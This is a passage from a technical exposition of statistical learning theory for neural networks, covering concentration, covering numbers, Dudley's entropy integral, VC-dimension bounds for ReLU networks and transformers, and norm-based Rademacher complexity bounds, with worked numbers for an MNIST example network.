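Almost sure convergence is a stronger property. It concerns a single endless stream of examples and asks whether $Z_n$ tends to zero along that stream. The Borel–Cantelli lemma supplies the link. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. Taking $\delta_n=1/n^2$, one finds that with probability one

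$$Z_n\le2R_n^\pm+b\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\quad\text{for all sufficiently large } n .$$

The deviations for successive $n$ depend heavily on each other because they share most of their examples, but the lemma does not require independence. The sum also shows that the probability of the inequality failing for at least one $n\ge60{,}000$ is at most $1/59{,}999$, so the guarantee covers someone who keeps adding images and checks the bound after each one. With $\delta_n=1/n$ the sum diverges and the argument fails, even though the probability that the bound holds at a given $n$ still approaches one as $n$ grows.

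For any fixed $s>0$, the sum $\sum_n e^{-2ns^2/b^2}$ is finite, so $Z_n-\mathbb EZ_n$ tends to zero almost surely for every class with bounded losses. Together with the converse, this proves that, for a fixed class, $Z_n$ tends to zero almost surely if and only if $R_n^\pm$ tends to zero, as Bartlett and colleagues state.

### What independence, boundedness and measurability contribute

The proof uses independence twice. In McDiarmid's inequality, it means that the examples already revealed do not affect the distribution of the remaining ones, and it lets us swap $z_i$ and $z_i'$ separately for each $i$ in symmetrisation. The assumption that the examples share a distribution matters less. Kůrková and Sanguineti point out that concentration around a mean needs only independence, and that identical distributions ensure that every example has the same mean. If the examples are independent but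 come from different distributions, the theorem holds with $r(f)$ replaced by the average of the $n$ risks.

Data augmentation makes training examples dependent. Suppose the 60,000 images are six slightly shifted versions of each of 10,000 independent originals. Changing one original changes six terms of the empirical risk and moves $Z_n$ by up to $6b/60{,}000=b/10{,}000$. The tail term is then 0.015, the same as for 10,000 independent examples, and all six versions of an original must share one random sign in the complexity.

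The theorem needs a bounded loss only for its tail bound. *Concentration Inequalities for Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objective Functions* (2025) proves the symmetrisation inequality without assuming bounded losses, for a countable class of functions whose absolute values all lie below one function with a finite mean. But if the loss is unbounded, a single example can move the empirical risk by any amount, so the constants $c_i$ in McDiarmid's inequality are infinite and it gives no useful bound.

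The probability that $Z_n>s$ is defined only if the set of samples with $Z_n>s$ is measurable, which can fail when $Z_n$ is a supremum over uncountably many networks. Many authors avoid the problem by assuming a countable class. For networks with a continuous loss such as the ramp loss, this assumption loses no generality. Both risks vary continuously with the weights, so the supremum over all real weights equals the supremum over rational weights, which form a countable set. This argument fails for the 0–1 error, which jumps as the weights change, but measurability still follows for any ordinary parameter set from a deeper result about projections of measurable sets.

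The theorem also requires $\mathcal F$ to be fixed in advance, which is easier to overlook. If the class depends on the sample, replacing one example may replace the whole set of networks, and $Z_n$ may change by far more than $b/n$.

### A proof checked by machine

Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalised most of the proof above in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their code covers the definitions of empirical and expected complexity, Hoeffding's lemma, McDiarmid's inequality, symmetrisation and the resulting tail bound. They also applied the result to linear predictors with bounded weights and added a Dudley-type entropy integral, which bounds the complexity through covering numbers.

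Their tail is $e^{-ns^2/(2b^2)}$ for functions with absolute value at most $b$. This is equivalent to the bound above, although the exponent is four times smaller, because such functions range over an interval of length $2b$. Subtracting $b/2$ from a loss in $[0,b]$ and applying their theorem with $b/2$ in place of $b$ gives $e^{-2ns^2/b^2}$. Working in Lean also required them to deal with measurability, which textbooks tend to skip. They proved the theorem for countable classes and then extended it to separable ones, where a countable subset determines the supremum.

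The 2025 preprint left the contraction lemma as future work. The project's code repository, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, has since gained contraction inequalities for finite classes and bounds in terms of the observed sample. A separate library, *FormalSLT*, contains modules for symmetrisation and contraction. *AI4SLT* (2026), another Lean project, criticises the formalisation by Sonoda and colleagues for controlling the entire function class, which leads to loose rates. The criticism is fair, though it applies equally to the theorem on paper. *AI4SLT* formalises localised bounds, which cover only functions near the best one. This required building much more of the underlying analysis, including carefully matching two notions of integral that written proofs treat as one.

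The supremum over a countable class is the limit of the suprema over its first $k$ members as $k$ grows, and the expected suprema converge too. The finite contraction inequality therefore extends to the class of all networks with rational weights, and by continuity to the class with real weights.

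## Networks of fixed width and depth, bounded by counting parameters

For a fixed architecture, we can bound the Rademacher complexity in the basic theorem by counting parameters, because a finite grid of weight settings represents the whole class up to a small error. This works as long as the weights are bounded. If they aren't, we instead count the ways the class can label $n$ given inputs.

### How far a small change in the weights moves the output

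Let every weight and bias lie between $-B$ and $B$, with $B\ge1$, and let every input coordinate lie between 0 and 1. For simplicity, let $m$ be at least the number of inputs as well as the hidden width. Take two networks with the same architecture whose parameters differ by at most $\eta$ each. Write $h_l$ for the largest absolute value that either network produces after layer $l$, and $\Delta_l$ for the largest difference between them there. Each unit adds up at most $m$ products and a bias, and the ReLU enlarges neither values nor differences, so

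$$h_l\le\big((m+1)B\big)^l,\qquad \Delta_l\le mB\,\Delta_{l-1}+\eta\,(m\,h_{l-1}+1).$$

The term $mB\,\Delta_{l-1}$ accounts for the difference from the layer below, and the other term comes from the change in layer $l$'s own parameters. By induction, the outputs differ by at most $L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}\eta$. Ou and Bölcskei start from the same inequality in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024).

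The constant grows exponentially with depth. In the example network each pixel is at most 1/28, so a unit in the first layer is at most $29B$, and the recursion gives a constant of $3\cdot29\cdot101\cdot101\,B^2$, about $890{,}000\,B^2$. With $B=1$, changing every weight by one millionth could move the output by up to 0.89. This worst case assumes that all the changes reinforce each other.

### A finite list of representatives

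The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of networks such that every network in the class has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of one of theirs on every example. To bound it, let each parameter take only $\lceil B/\eta\rceil$ evenly spaced values, which leaves no parameter further than $\eta$ from an allowed value. Since the ramp loss has $\Lambda=1/\gamma$, a small enough $\eta$ gives

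$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le p\log\frac{C}{\varepsilon},\qquad C=1+\frac{L(m+1)^LB^L}{\gamma},\qquad 0<\varepsilon\le1 .$$

The same grid works for every narrower network of the same depth, since setting some weights to zero removes units. With $d$ inputs, Jiao and colleagues count $p=(L-2)m^2+Lm+dm+1$ parameters in total.

Although $C$ is exponential in the depth, only its logarithm matters, and $\log C$ is about $L\log((m+1)B)+\log(L/\gamma)$. Doubling the weight limit $B$ adds $L\log2$ to $\log C$. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore of order $pL\log(mB)$ when $\varepsilon$ is not too small, so the depth $L$ appears as a factor in addition to $p$.

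A better choice of representatives cannot remove that factor. For networks with width and depth of at least 60, Ou and Bölcskei prove that the logarithm of the covering number of the outputs is at least a constant times $m^2L\log((m+1)^LB^L/\varepsilon)$, which is the same order as their upper bound. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about one over 92 million in the lower, so the result settles how the covering number scales but is of little use for calculating it.

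Replacing a network by its representative moves its empirical risk and its population risk by at most $\varepsilon$ each. The union bound over the representatives then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Z_n\le2\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the example network with $B=\gamma=1$, $\log C$ is 13.7. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound on $Z_n$ is 3.6, compared with 4.05 for the list of all networks with 32-bit weights. With $B=10$, the bound is 4.3. All three bounds are vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.1 with $B=1$ would take about 95 million images.

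### Dudley's entropy integral

The bound above contains $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the error is of order $\sqrt{p\log(C\sqrt n)/n}$, which is slightly worse than $1/\sqrt n$. The extra logarithm appears because the union bound treats the representatives as unrelated, although many are close together.

Richard Dudley's chaining argument uses lists at many scales. Represent each network by a member of a coarse list, then by a member of a list twice as fine, and so on. Two successive representatives differ by at most a few times the current scale $\varepsilon_k$, so Massart's lemma bounds the contribution of that step by a multiple of $\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon_k)/n}$. The finer lists are longer, but their steps are shorter. Adding up the steps gives an integral. For losses between 0 and 1, in the version that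 Jiao and colleagues state,

$$R_n\le\inf_{0<\alpha<1}\Big(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon\Big).$$

They require the class to contain the zero function, which we can arrange by subtracting one member's loss from all the others. Here the integral converges at zero, so we may let $\alpha$ tend to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\int_0^1\sqrt{p\log\frac C\varepsilon}\;d\varepsilon\le\sqrt{p\int_0^1\log\frac C\varepsilon\;d\varepsilon}=\sqrt{p\,(1+\log C)},$$

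and therefore $R_n\le12\sqrt{p(1+\log C)/n}$. The logarithm of $n$ has gone.

Chaining improves only the rate. For the example network, Dudley's bound on $R_n$ is 56, while a single list with Massart's lemma gives 3.5. With the constant 12 in Dudley's bound, the single list would still give the smaller bound at $n=10^{3000}$. Chaining matters for theorems about rates and for classes whose covering numbers grow much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

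### Without a limit on the weights

If $B$ is infinite, so is $C$, and no finite list covers the class. The margin also becomes meaningless, because rescaling the last layer changes it without changing any prediction. So we return to the 0–1 error, which depends only on the sign of the output.

On $n$ fixed images, a classifier's errors form a string of $n$ zeros and ones. Infinitely many networks can produce only finitely many such strings. The growth function $\Pi(n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any $n$ inputs. Massart's lemma, applied to the strings, gives

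$$2R_n\le\sqrt{\frac{2\log\Pi(n)}{n}} .$$

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in all possible ways, and its VC dimension $v$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. The growth function $\Pi(n)$ equals $2^n$ for $n\le v$. For $n>v$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Zhao uses for the same purpose, gives $\Pi(n)\le(en/v)^v$. Growth is then polynomial in $n$ instead of exponential, and the complexity is at most of order $\sqrt{v\log(n/v)/n}$.

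Chaining removes this logarithm too, provided the covering bound does not involve $n$. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026), a paper on causal estimation, uses such a bound. If we measure distance by the root mean square difference, the logarithm of the covering number is at most $2v\log(c/\varepsilon)$, where $c$ depends only on the range of the functions. Dudley's integral then gives $R_n$ of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. Jiao and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference on the sample, so their covering bound contains $n$ and the logarithm remains.

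The number of parameters alone does not determine $v$. In Zhao's example, the family of classifiers that output the sign of $\sin(ax)$ has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, since a large enough $a$ can match any labels on suitably chosen points. A bound for neural networks therefore has to use their structure.

### Counting sign patterns layer by layer

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers is at most of order $pL\log p$.

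Their proof fixes the $n$ inputs and treats the network's output as a function of its parameters. It uses a lemma, which goes back to Hugh Warren, that $M$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $q\le M$ variables can produce at most $2(2eMD/q)^q$ different sign patterns as the variables range over all real values.

In the first layer, the value that enters a unit for a given input is linear in that unit's weights. The signs of these values, over all units and all $n$ inputs, divide the parameter space into regions. Inside a region we know which ReLU units are on and which are off for every input, so each unit outputs either zero or the value that entered it. The values that enter the second layer are then polynomials of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. Their signs divide each region further, and the argument continues to the output. Let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$ and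 $q_i$ the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$. Then, for $n\ge\sum_iq_i$,

$$\Pi(n)\le\prod_{i=1}^L2\Big(\frac{2e\,n\,k_i\,i}{q_i}\Big)^{q_i} .$$

The logarithm of the right side is at most of order $pL\log n$, because each $q_i$ is at most $p$. If the class shatters $v$ inputs, then $2^v\le\Pi(v)$, and solving for $v$ gives the bound.

The factor $L$ appears because the first layer's weights enter the count again at every later layer. In a network of sign units, each unit passes on only a bit, which is fixed inside a region, so later layers do not depend on earlier weights there. Zhao's bound for such networks is of order $p\log p$, without the factor $L$. For activations made of polynomial pieces of higher degree, the degrees multiply from layer to layer, and the best bounds in terms of $p$ and $L$ contain a term of order $pL^2$.

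Parameters near the input therefore contribute more to the bound than parameters near the output. Bartlett and colleagues replace $L$ by an effective depth $\bar L=\frac1p\sum_iq_i$, which lies between 1 and $L$. In the example network, 78,500 of the 88,701 parameters belong to the first layer, so the effective depth is 2.88, and their explicit formula bounds the VC dimension by 3.9 million. A simpler bound uses the fact that a class of $M$ classifiers cannot shatter more than $\log_2M$ inputs. With 32-bit weights, the example network can represent at most $2^{32\cdot 88{,}701}$ classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most 2.8 million.

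Leaving out constants, $pL\log p$ is about 3 million for the example. With 60,000 images, $\sqrt{pL\log p/n}$ is about 7, so the bound is vacuous. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires $pL\log p/n$ to be at most 0.01, which takes roughly 300 million images. Putting the explicit bound on $\Pi(n)$ into Massart's lemma raises this to about 740 million, and the resulting bound falls below 1 only when $n$ reaches about 4.8 million.

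The same results hold for real-valued outputs, with the pseudodimension in place of the VC dimension. The pseudodimension is the largest number of inputs $x_i$ for which one can choose thresholds $t_i$ so that, for every subset of the inputs, some network in the class exceeds the thresholds on exactly that subset. If we add an input connected only to the output unit, with weight $-1$, and set it to $t_i$, the new output is positive exactly when the original output exceeds $t_i$. The pseudodimension is therefore at most the VC dimension of the class of these slightly larger networks.

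### Storing labels in binary digits

Bartlett and colleagues also show that the upper bound is nearly the best possible. For sufficiently large $L$ and $p/L$, some ReLU network with at most $p$ parameters and $L$ layers has a VC dimension of at least a constant times $pL\log(p/L)$. A single real-valued parameter has unlimited digits, so it can store many labels, which a deep network can extract.

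The construction shatters $J\cdot Q$ inputs. Each input has a block of $J$ coordinates and a block of $Q$ coordinates, with a single 1 in each block and zeros elsewhere, so the positions of the 1s give a pair $(j,i)$. Suppose each pair has an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. For each $j$, the $Q$ labels become the binary digits of a number $a_j$ between 0 and 1. The first layer has one unit with weights $a_1,\dots,a_J$, which outputs $a_j$. The remaining layers have to find digit $i$ of $a_j$.

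They do so in rounds, each reading $r$ digits and taking five layers. A round divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^r$ equal parts and uses $2^r$ small groups of five units to detect which part contains the number, which determines its first $r$ digits. The network then multiplies the number by $2^r$ and subtracts the integer part, leaving the remaining digits for the next round. After the last round, the network uses the $Q$-coordinate block of the input to select the digit to output.

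A network with 103 layers but the same 88,701 parameters as the example has room for 20 rounds. If each round reads one digit, the network can store 20 digits in each of 88,059 parameters and shatter 1.76 million inputs. If each round reads four digits, the detectors take up more parameters, but each stored number has 80 digits, and the network shatters 6.7 million inputs. An earlier version of the construction, from 1998, read one digit per round and gave a lower bound of order $pL$. Reading several digits per round adds the factor $\log(p/L)$.

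The technique cannot raise the lower bound any further. To output the last digit of a $Q$-digit number, a network must compute a function that flips between 0 and 1 about $2^Q$ times as the number increases. Bartlett and colleagues deduce that $Q$ is at most of order $L\log(p/L)$, because a ReLU network's output, as a function of one input, has a limited number of linear pieces. The remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds matters only for networks whose depth is almost as large as their number of parameters.

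These networks are very different from the ones people train. Some of their weights are as large as $2^{Q+2}$, and the stored numbers need $Q$ exact digits. With 32-bit weights, the network that reads four digits per round cannot exist, because 6.7 million exceeds the limit of 2.8 million. The example network also has only three layers, and the construction needs at least eight.

### How fast width and depth may grow

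For a fixed architecture, $v$ is fixed, and the mean of $Z_n$ is at most of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. By McDiarmid's inequality, for any fixed $s>0$, the probability that $Z_n$ exceeds $s$ falls exponentially with $n$ once the mean is below $s$. So with probability approaching one, every network with that architecture has training error within $s$ of its true error, whatever the distribution of the data and however large the weights.

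Now let the architecture grow with the sample, with $p_n$ parameters and $L_n$ layers. The uniform deviation tends to zero with probability approaching one if

$$\frac{p_nL_n\log p_n}{n}\to0 .$$

If $p_n$ tends to infinity, then with probability at least $1-2e^{-2p_nL_n\log p_n}$, $Z_n$ is at most a constant times the square root of this ratio. For weights of size at most $B$ and the ramp loss, the covering bound gives the analogous condition $p_nL_n\log(m_nB)/n\to0$. With a fixed number of inputs, the condition limits width and depth as follows.

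| What grows with $n$ | Order of $p$ | Ratio that must tend to zero |
|---|---|---|
| width, with two layers | $m$ | $m\log m/n$ |
| width, with a fixed depth of three or more | $m^2$ | $m^2\log m/n$ |
| depth, with a fixed width | $L$ | $L^2\log L/n$ |
| width and depth | $m^2L$ | $m^2L^2\log(mL)/n$ |

Up to logarithmic factors, a network with three or more layers can be about $\sqrt n$ wide, or a narrow network can be about $\sqrt n$ deep, but a network cannot be both. Theorems on regression use networks well within these limits. Ou and Bölcskei fix the width and let the depth grow as $n^{1/6}$, and a theorem of Jiao and colleagues fixes the depth and lets the width grow as $n^{d/(8\beta+2d)}$, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the target function.

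At practical sizes, the bound is useful only for very small networks. With 60,000 images and three layers, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants, requires $p\log p$ to be at most about 200, which allows around 50 parameters. A single unit connected to all 784 pixels has 785 parameters, including its bias.

### What the lower bound means for ordinary data

The lower bound on the VC dimension limits how small a uniform deviation any theorem can guarantee for all distributions. Suppose that a class shatters $v$ inputs, that the data are uniform on those inputs, and that every label is $+1$. For any subset of the inputs, some network in the class misclassifies exactly that subset. The uniform deviation is then half the sum, over the $v$ inputs, of the absolute difference between the input's frequency in the sample and $1/v$. When $n$ is several times larger than $v$, the mean deviation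 is about $0.4\sqrt{v/n}$. A class that shatters a million inputs therefore needs about 16 million examples to bring the mean deviation down to 0.1 on this distribution.

Real data are not uniform on a shattered set. The inputs in the digit construction are all zeros except for two ones, unlike any photograph. If a distribution put all its weight on 100 images, each with a fixed label, then with $n=60{,}000$ the mean of $Z_n$ would be at most about 0.016, even for a network with a trillion parameters. The relevant quantity is the number of labellings that the class can produce on a typical sample, which may be far smaller than the growth function. Zhao makes the same objection to worst-case counting, and adds that the count includes labellings that gradient descent would never reach.

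*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the VC dimension overstates the problem for every reasonable distribution. The VC dimension concerns the existence of one shattered set. Shattering every set of $N$ points is a much stronger requirement, which takes at least of order $N$ parameters by a 1997 result of Eduardo Sontag. But the difficult sets contain points that are extremely close together, and far smaller networks suffice when the points are farther apart. Yang and Yang construct networks that fit any labels on any $N$ points in the unit ball of a space of fixed dimension, provided that $m^2L^2\log m$ is at least of order $N\log N$ and the distance between points is no smaller than some power of $1/N$. A narrow network can do this with about $\sqrt{N\log N}$ parameters.

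Their construction projects the points onto a line, sorts them into blocks and encodes each block's positions and labels in the digits of a few large numbers. The network looks up the numbers for the input's block and decodes them until it finds the matching position. Encoding data in digits therefore works on ordinary points as well as artificial ones.

Points drawn uniformly from a ball in a fixed number of dimensions satisfy the separation condition with probability approaching one. A class that can fit any labels on the sample has $R_n=\tfrac12$, and by the converse of symmetrisation the mean of $Z_n$ is then at least about $\tfrac14$. So even for this simple distribution, the uniform deviation tends to zero if $m^2L^2\log(mL)/n$ does, and it stays large if $m^2L^2\log m$ exceeds a constant times $n\log n$. The two conditions differ only by logarithmic factors, but the construction requires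 depth to grow at least as fast as $\log n$, so the result does not cover shallow networks such as the example.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these bounds mainly as steps in longer proofs. In *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the pseudodimension $v$ of the network class enters an estimation error of order $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* first shows that adding a selector for one output to a multi-output network gives a ReLU network with on the order of $p$ parameters and one more layer. It then applies the $pL\log p$ bound to the combined network and converts it into a bound on the covering number.

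Bounds on the VC dimension also limit how well an architecture can approximate smooth functions, a question that involves no data. Suppose an architecture can approximate, to within $\varepsilon$, every function of $d$ variables whose derivatives up to order $s$ are bounded by a fixed constant. These functions include sums of small bumps centred on a grid of $N^d$ points, with each bump included or omitted independently. If the bumps are a few times taller than $\varepsilon$, thresholding the approximations at half the bump height labels the grid points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least $N^d$. The bumps can be as tall as a constant times $N^{-s}$, so we can choose $N^d$ of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$.

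*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies this argument to networks whose activation is a power of the ReLU, with VC bounds of order $p^2$ and $pL^2\log p$. The $p^2$ bound implies that $p$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}$. With ten variables, $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is of order 100,000 parameters. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) uses the same argument for transformers. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, and according to the paper, its VC bound should be tighter.

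*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention, a simplified form of attention. In an attention layer, each position in the input sequence collects information from other positions according to scores. Standard transformers take an average whose weights depend exponentially on the scores, while hard attention uses only the positions with the highest score. For sequences of length $T$, the VC dimension is at most of order $pL\log(Tp)$, and for some architectures it is at least of order $pL\log(Tp/L)$.

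The upper bound extends the count of sign patterns. Which position has the highest score depends on the signs of differences between scores, and within a region these differences are polynomials in the parameters. Each layer adds of order $npT^3$ such polynomials, but the bound depends on the logarithm of their number, so it grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For a model with 100 million parameters, 12 layers and sequences of 1,000 tokens, $pL\log(Tp)$ is about 30 billion. Making the sequences a thousand times longer raises it by only 27%. For the lower bound, the input sequence lists every pattern of about $\log_2T$ labels, and a parameter stores the position of the right pattern instead of digits.

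The method fails for standard attention because the exponential function is not a polynomial. According to Yang and colleagues, the best known upper bound in that case grows as a power of $T$ rather than logarithmically.

They also consider a model that writes out $T'$ intermediate steps before its answer, with all the steps included in the training data. Choosing any model that reproduces every step on the training data gives an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with about $pL\log((T+T')p)/\varepsilon$ examples, apart from a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and a term for the failure probability. No other learning rule can do much better in the worst case. The rate is $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ because they assume that some model in the class is always right, as in the bound for finite classes.

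Parameter counting has also become the benchmark for bounds meant to improve on it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) compares its results with a sample size of order $pL$, up to logarithms, and seeks a smaller one when the weight matrices are close to having low rank. For a single layer whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, both its bound and a bound based on the size of the weights again give the number of weights.

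## Networks with bounded weight norms

For linear predictors, the complexity bound depends on the norm of the weight vector, not on the input dimension. Norm-based bounds extend this to deep networks by limiting the norm of each weight matrix but not the width.

The two most important measures of the size of a weight matrix $W$ are the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm $\|W\|$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If $W$ has rank $r$, then $\|W\|\le\|W\|_F\le\sqrt r\,\|W\|$. Let $\|W_l\|_F\le A_l$ for each layer, and let $A=A_1A_2\cdots A_L$ be the norm product. Unless stated otherwise, the networks below have one output, ReLU units and no biases. Without its biases, the example network has 88,500 parameters.

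### Peeling off one layer at a time

Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro proved in 2015 that the complexity of such a class is at most of order $2^LA/\sqrt n$ when inputs have length at most 1. Their method, peeling, bounds the complexity of networks with $L$ layers by that of networks with $L-1$ layers and repeats the step until only the inputs remain.

The step rests on a lemma, here in the general form of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Let $g$ be a convex, increasing function with no negative values, and let $h$ range over any class of vector-valued functions, such as the outputs of the layers below. Then

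$$\mathbb E\sup_{h,\;\|W\|_F\le a}g\Big(\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(Wh(x_i))\Big\|\Big)\le2\,\mathbb E\sup_h g\Big(a\,\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ih(x_i)\Big\|\Big).$$

The proof begins by removing the width. Let $w_j$ be the rows of $W$ and $q_j=w_j/\|w_j\|$ their directions. Since $\sigma(ct)=c\,\sigma(t)$ for $c\ge0$,

$$\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\sigma(Wh(x_i))\Big\|^2=\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\Big(\sum_i\varepsilon_i\sigma(\langle q_j,h(x_i)\rangle)\Big)^2 .$$

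The factors $\|w_j\|^2$ add up to at most $a^2$, so the sum is largest when one unit has all of the weight. The supremum over matrices therefore becomes a supremum over a single unit vector $q$, and the norm becomes an absolute value. Because $g(|t|)\le g(t)+g(-t)$ and the signs are symmetric, we can drop the absolute value if we multiply the bound by 2.

It remains to remove the ReLU, one example at a time, as in the contraction lemma. Fix all signs but one. Let $v$ be the number that enters the ReLU for the remaining example, and let $u$ be the signed sum over the others, both scaled by $a$. We need

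$$\sup g(u+\sigma(v))+\sup g(u-\sigma(v))\le\sup g(u+v)+\sup g(u-v).$$

Since $\sigma(v)\ge v$, the second supremum on the left is at most the second on the right. Suppose that $(u_1,v_1)$ attains the first supremum on the left. If $v_1\ge0$, then $\sigma(v_1)=v_1$ and the inequality holds. If $v_1<0$, then the first supremum on the left is $g(u_1)$, and the second is no larger because $u-\sigma(v)\le u+\sigma(v)\le u_1$ for every pair. By convexity $2g(u_1)\le g(u_1+v_1)+g(u_1-v_1)$, so the inequality holds in this case too. If no pair attains the supremum, the same argument works with pairs that come arbitrarily close to it.

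Taking $g(t)=\max(t,0)$ gives ordinary peeling. The last layer is a single row of length at most $A_L$ and adds no factor of 2, while each of the other $L-1$ layers adds one. This leaves $2^{L-1}A\,\mathbb E\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\|$, so $R_n(\mathcal F)\le2^{L-1}A/\sqrt n$ for inputs of length at most 1. Even if every matrix has norm 1, the factor is 4 with three layers and over 500 million with thirty. Golowich and colleagues note that one cannot in general avoid the factor of 2 in a single step. Slides for a 2025 course at the University of Washington still present a norm bound with a factor of 2 per layer. According to the slides, such bounds are rarely below 1 for values found in practice.

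### From $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$

The improvement by Golowich and colleagues is to peel inside an exponential, so that the factors of 2 end up inside a logarithm. Their theorem says that for any fixed inputs

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac An\big(\sqrt{2\log2\cdot L}+1\big)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{B\,A\,\big(\sqrt{2\log 2\cdot L}+1\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ is now the largest length of an input.

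For the proof, let $t>0$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$n\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac1t\log\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\exp\Big(t\sum_i\varepsilon_if(x_i)\Big).$$

Write $f(x)=W_L\sigma(h(x))$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the exponent is at most $tA_L\|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\sigma(h(x_i))\|$. Now apply the lemma with an exponential function as $g$, once for each layer with a ReLU. Each application multiplies the expectation by 2 and moves one more norm limit into the exponent. If we allow a factor of 2 for every layer, as Golowich and colleagues do,

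$$n\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac1t\log\big(2^L\,\mathbb E\,e^{tZ}\big)=\frac{L\log2}t+\frac1t\log\mathbb E\,e^{tZ},\qquad Z=A\,\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\Big\| .$$

No weights remain in $Z$, which depends only on the signs. Let $V^2=\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$. The calculation for linear predictors gives $\mathbb EZ\le AV$. Reversing the sign $\varepsilon_i$ changes $Z$ by at most $2A\|x_i\|$, so the exponential inequality behind McDiarmid's theorem gives

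$$\mathbb E\,e^{t(Z-\mathbb EZ)}\le\exp\Big(\frac{t^2}8\sum_i4A^2\|x_i\|^2\Big)=e^{t^2A^2V^2/2}.$$

Altogether, $n\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le L\log2/t+tA^2V^2/2+AV$. The choice $t=\sqrt{2\log2\cdot L}/(AV)$ minimises the right side and gives the theorem. Only $L-1$ layers have a ReLU, so the proof also works with $L-1$ in place of $L$, but this noticeably improves the bound only for shallow networks.

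A faster-growing $g$ would further reduce the dependence on depth, but the proof needs $\mathbb E\,g(Z)$ to be finite and manageable. Golowich and colleagues point out that this expectation is hard to control once $g$ grows faster than an exponential.

### The example network

For the three-layer network with $n=60{,}000$, inputs of length at most 1 and margin $\gamma=1$, the factor $\sqrt{2\log2\cdot3}+1$ is 3.04. If every layer has Frobenius norm at most 3, then $A=27$ and the complexity term $2R_n/\gamma$ is 0.67. With a limit of 10 per layer, $A=1{,}000$ and the term is 25. Replacing $L$ with $L-1$ in the factor reduces the 0.67 to 0.59.

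The bound of 0.67 is below 1, unlike every bound from counting parameters, and it would be the same for layers of a million units. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 2.7 million images, compared with roughly 300 million for the VC bound without its constants. With a norm of 10 per layer, it would take 3.7 billion images, so neither bounding norms nor counting parameters is better for all weights. With 60,000 images, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 requires a norm product of about 4, or 1.6 per layer.

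Such norms are small. Kaiming initialisation, a common method for ReLU networks, draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. For the example network, the three Frobenius norms are then about 14, 14 and 1.4. Their product is about 283, and the complexity term is 7 before training begins.

Using the actual lengths of the images tightens the bound. In the MNIST training set, pixel values between 0 and 1 have mean 0.13 and standard deviation 0.31, so after division by 28 the root mean square length of an image is 0.33. The version of the theorem for fixed inputs then reduces 0.67 to 0.22 and 25 to 8.3, but it has the larger tail term of 0.019 that goes with the empirical complexity.

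Biases make the bound worse. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) absorbs them into the weights by appending a constant 1 to the input and adding a unit to each hidden layer to pass it on. The extra unit adds 1 to the squared Frobenius norm of every matrix except the last. If the weights and biases of each layer together have norm 3, the norm product rises from 27 to 30 and the largest input length from 1 to $\sqrt2$, which raises the complexity term from 0.67 to 1.05.

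Other norms allow the same proof. Golowich and colleagues limit the row sum of each matrix, the largest sum of absolute weights entering one unit. Their result covers any activation that is zero at zero and never changes faster than its input. If $K$ is the product of the row-sum limits, $d$ the number of inputs and $s$ the largest root mean square value of any input coordinate, then

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\frac{Ks}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2(L+\log d)} .$$

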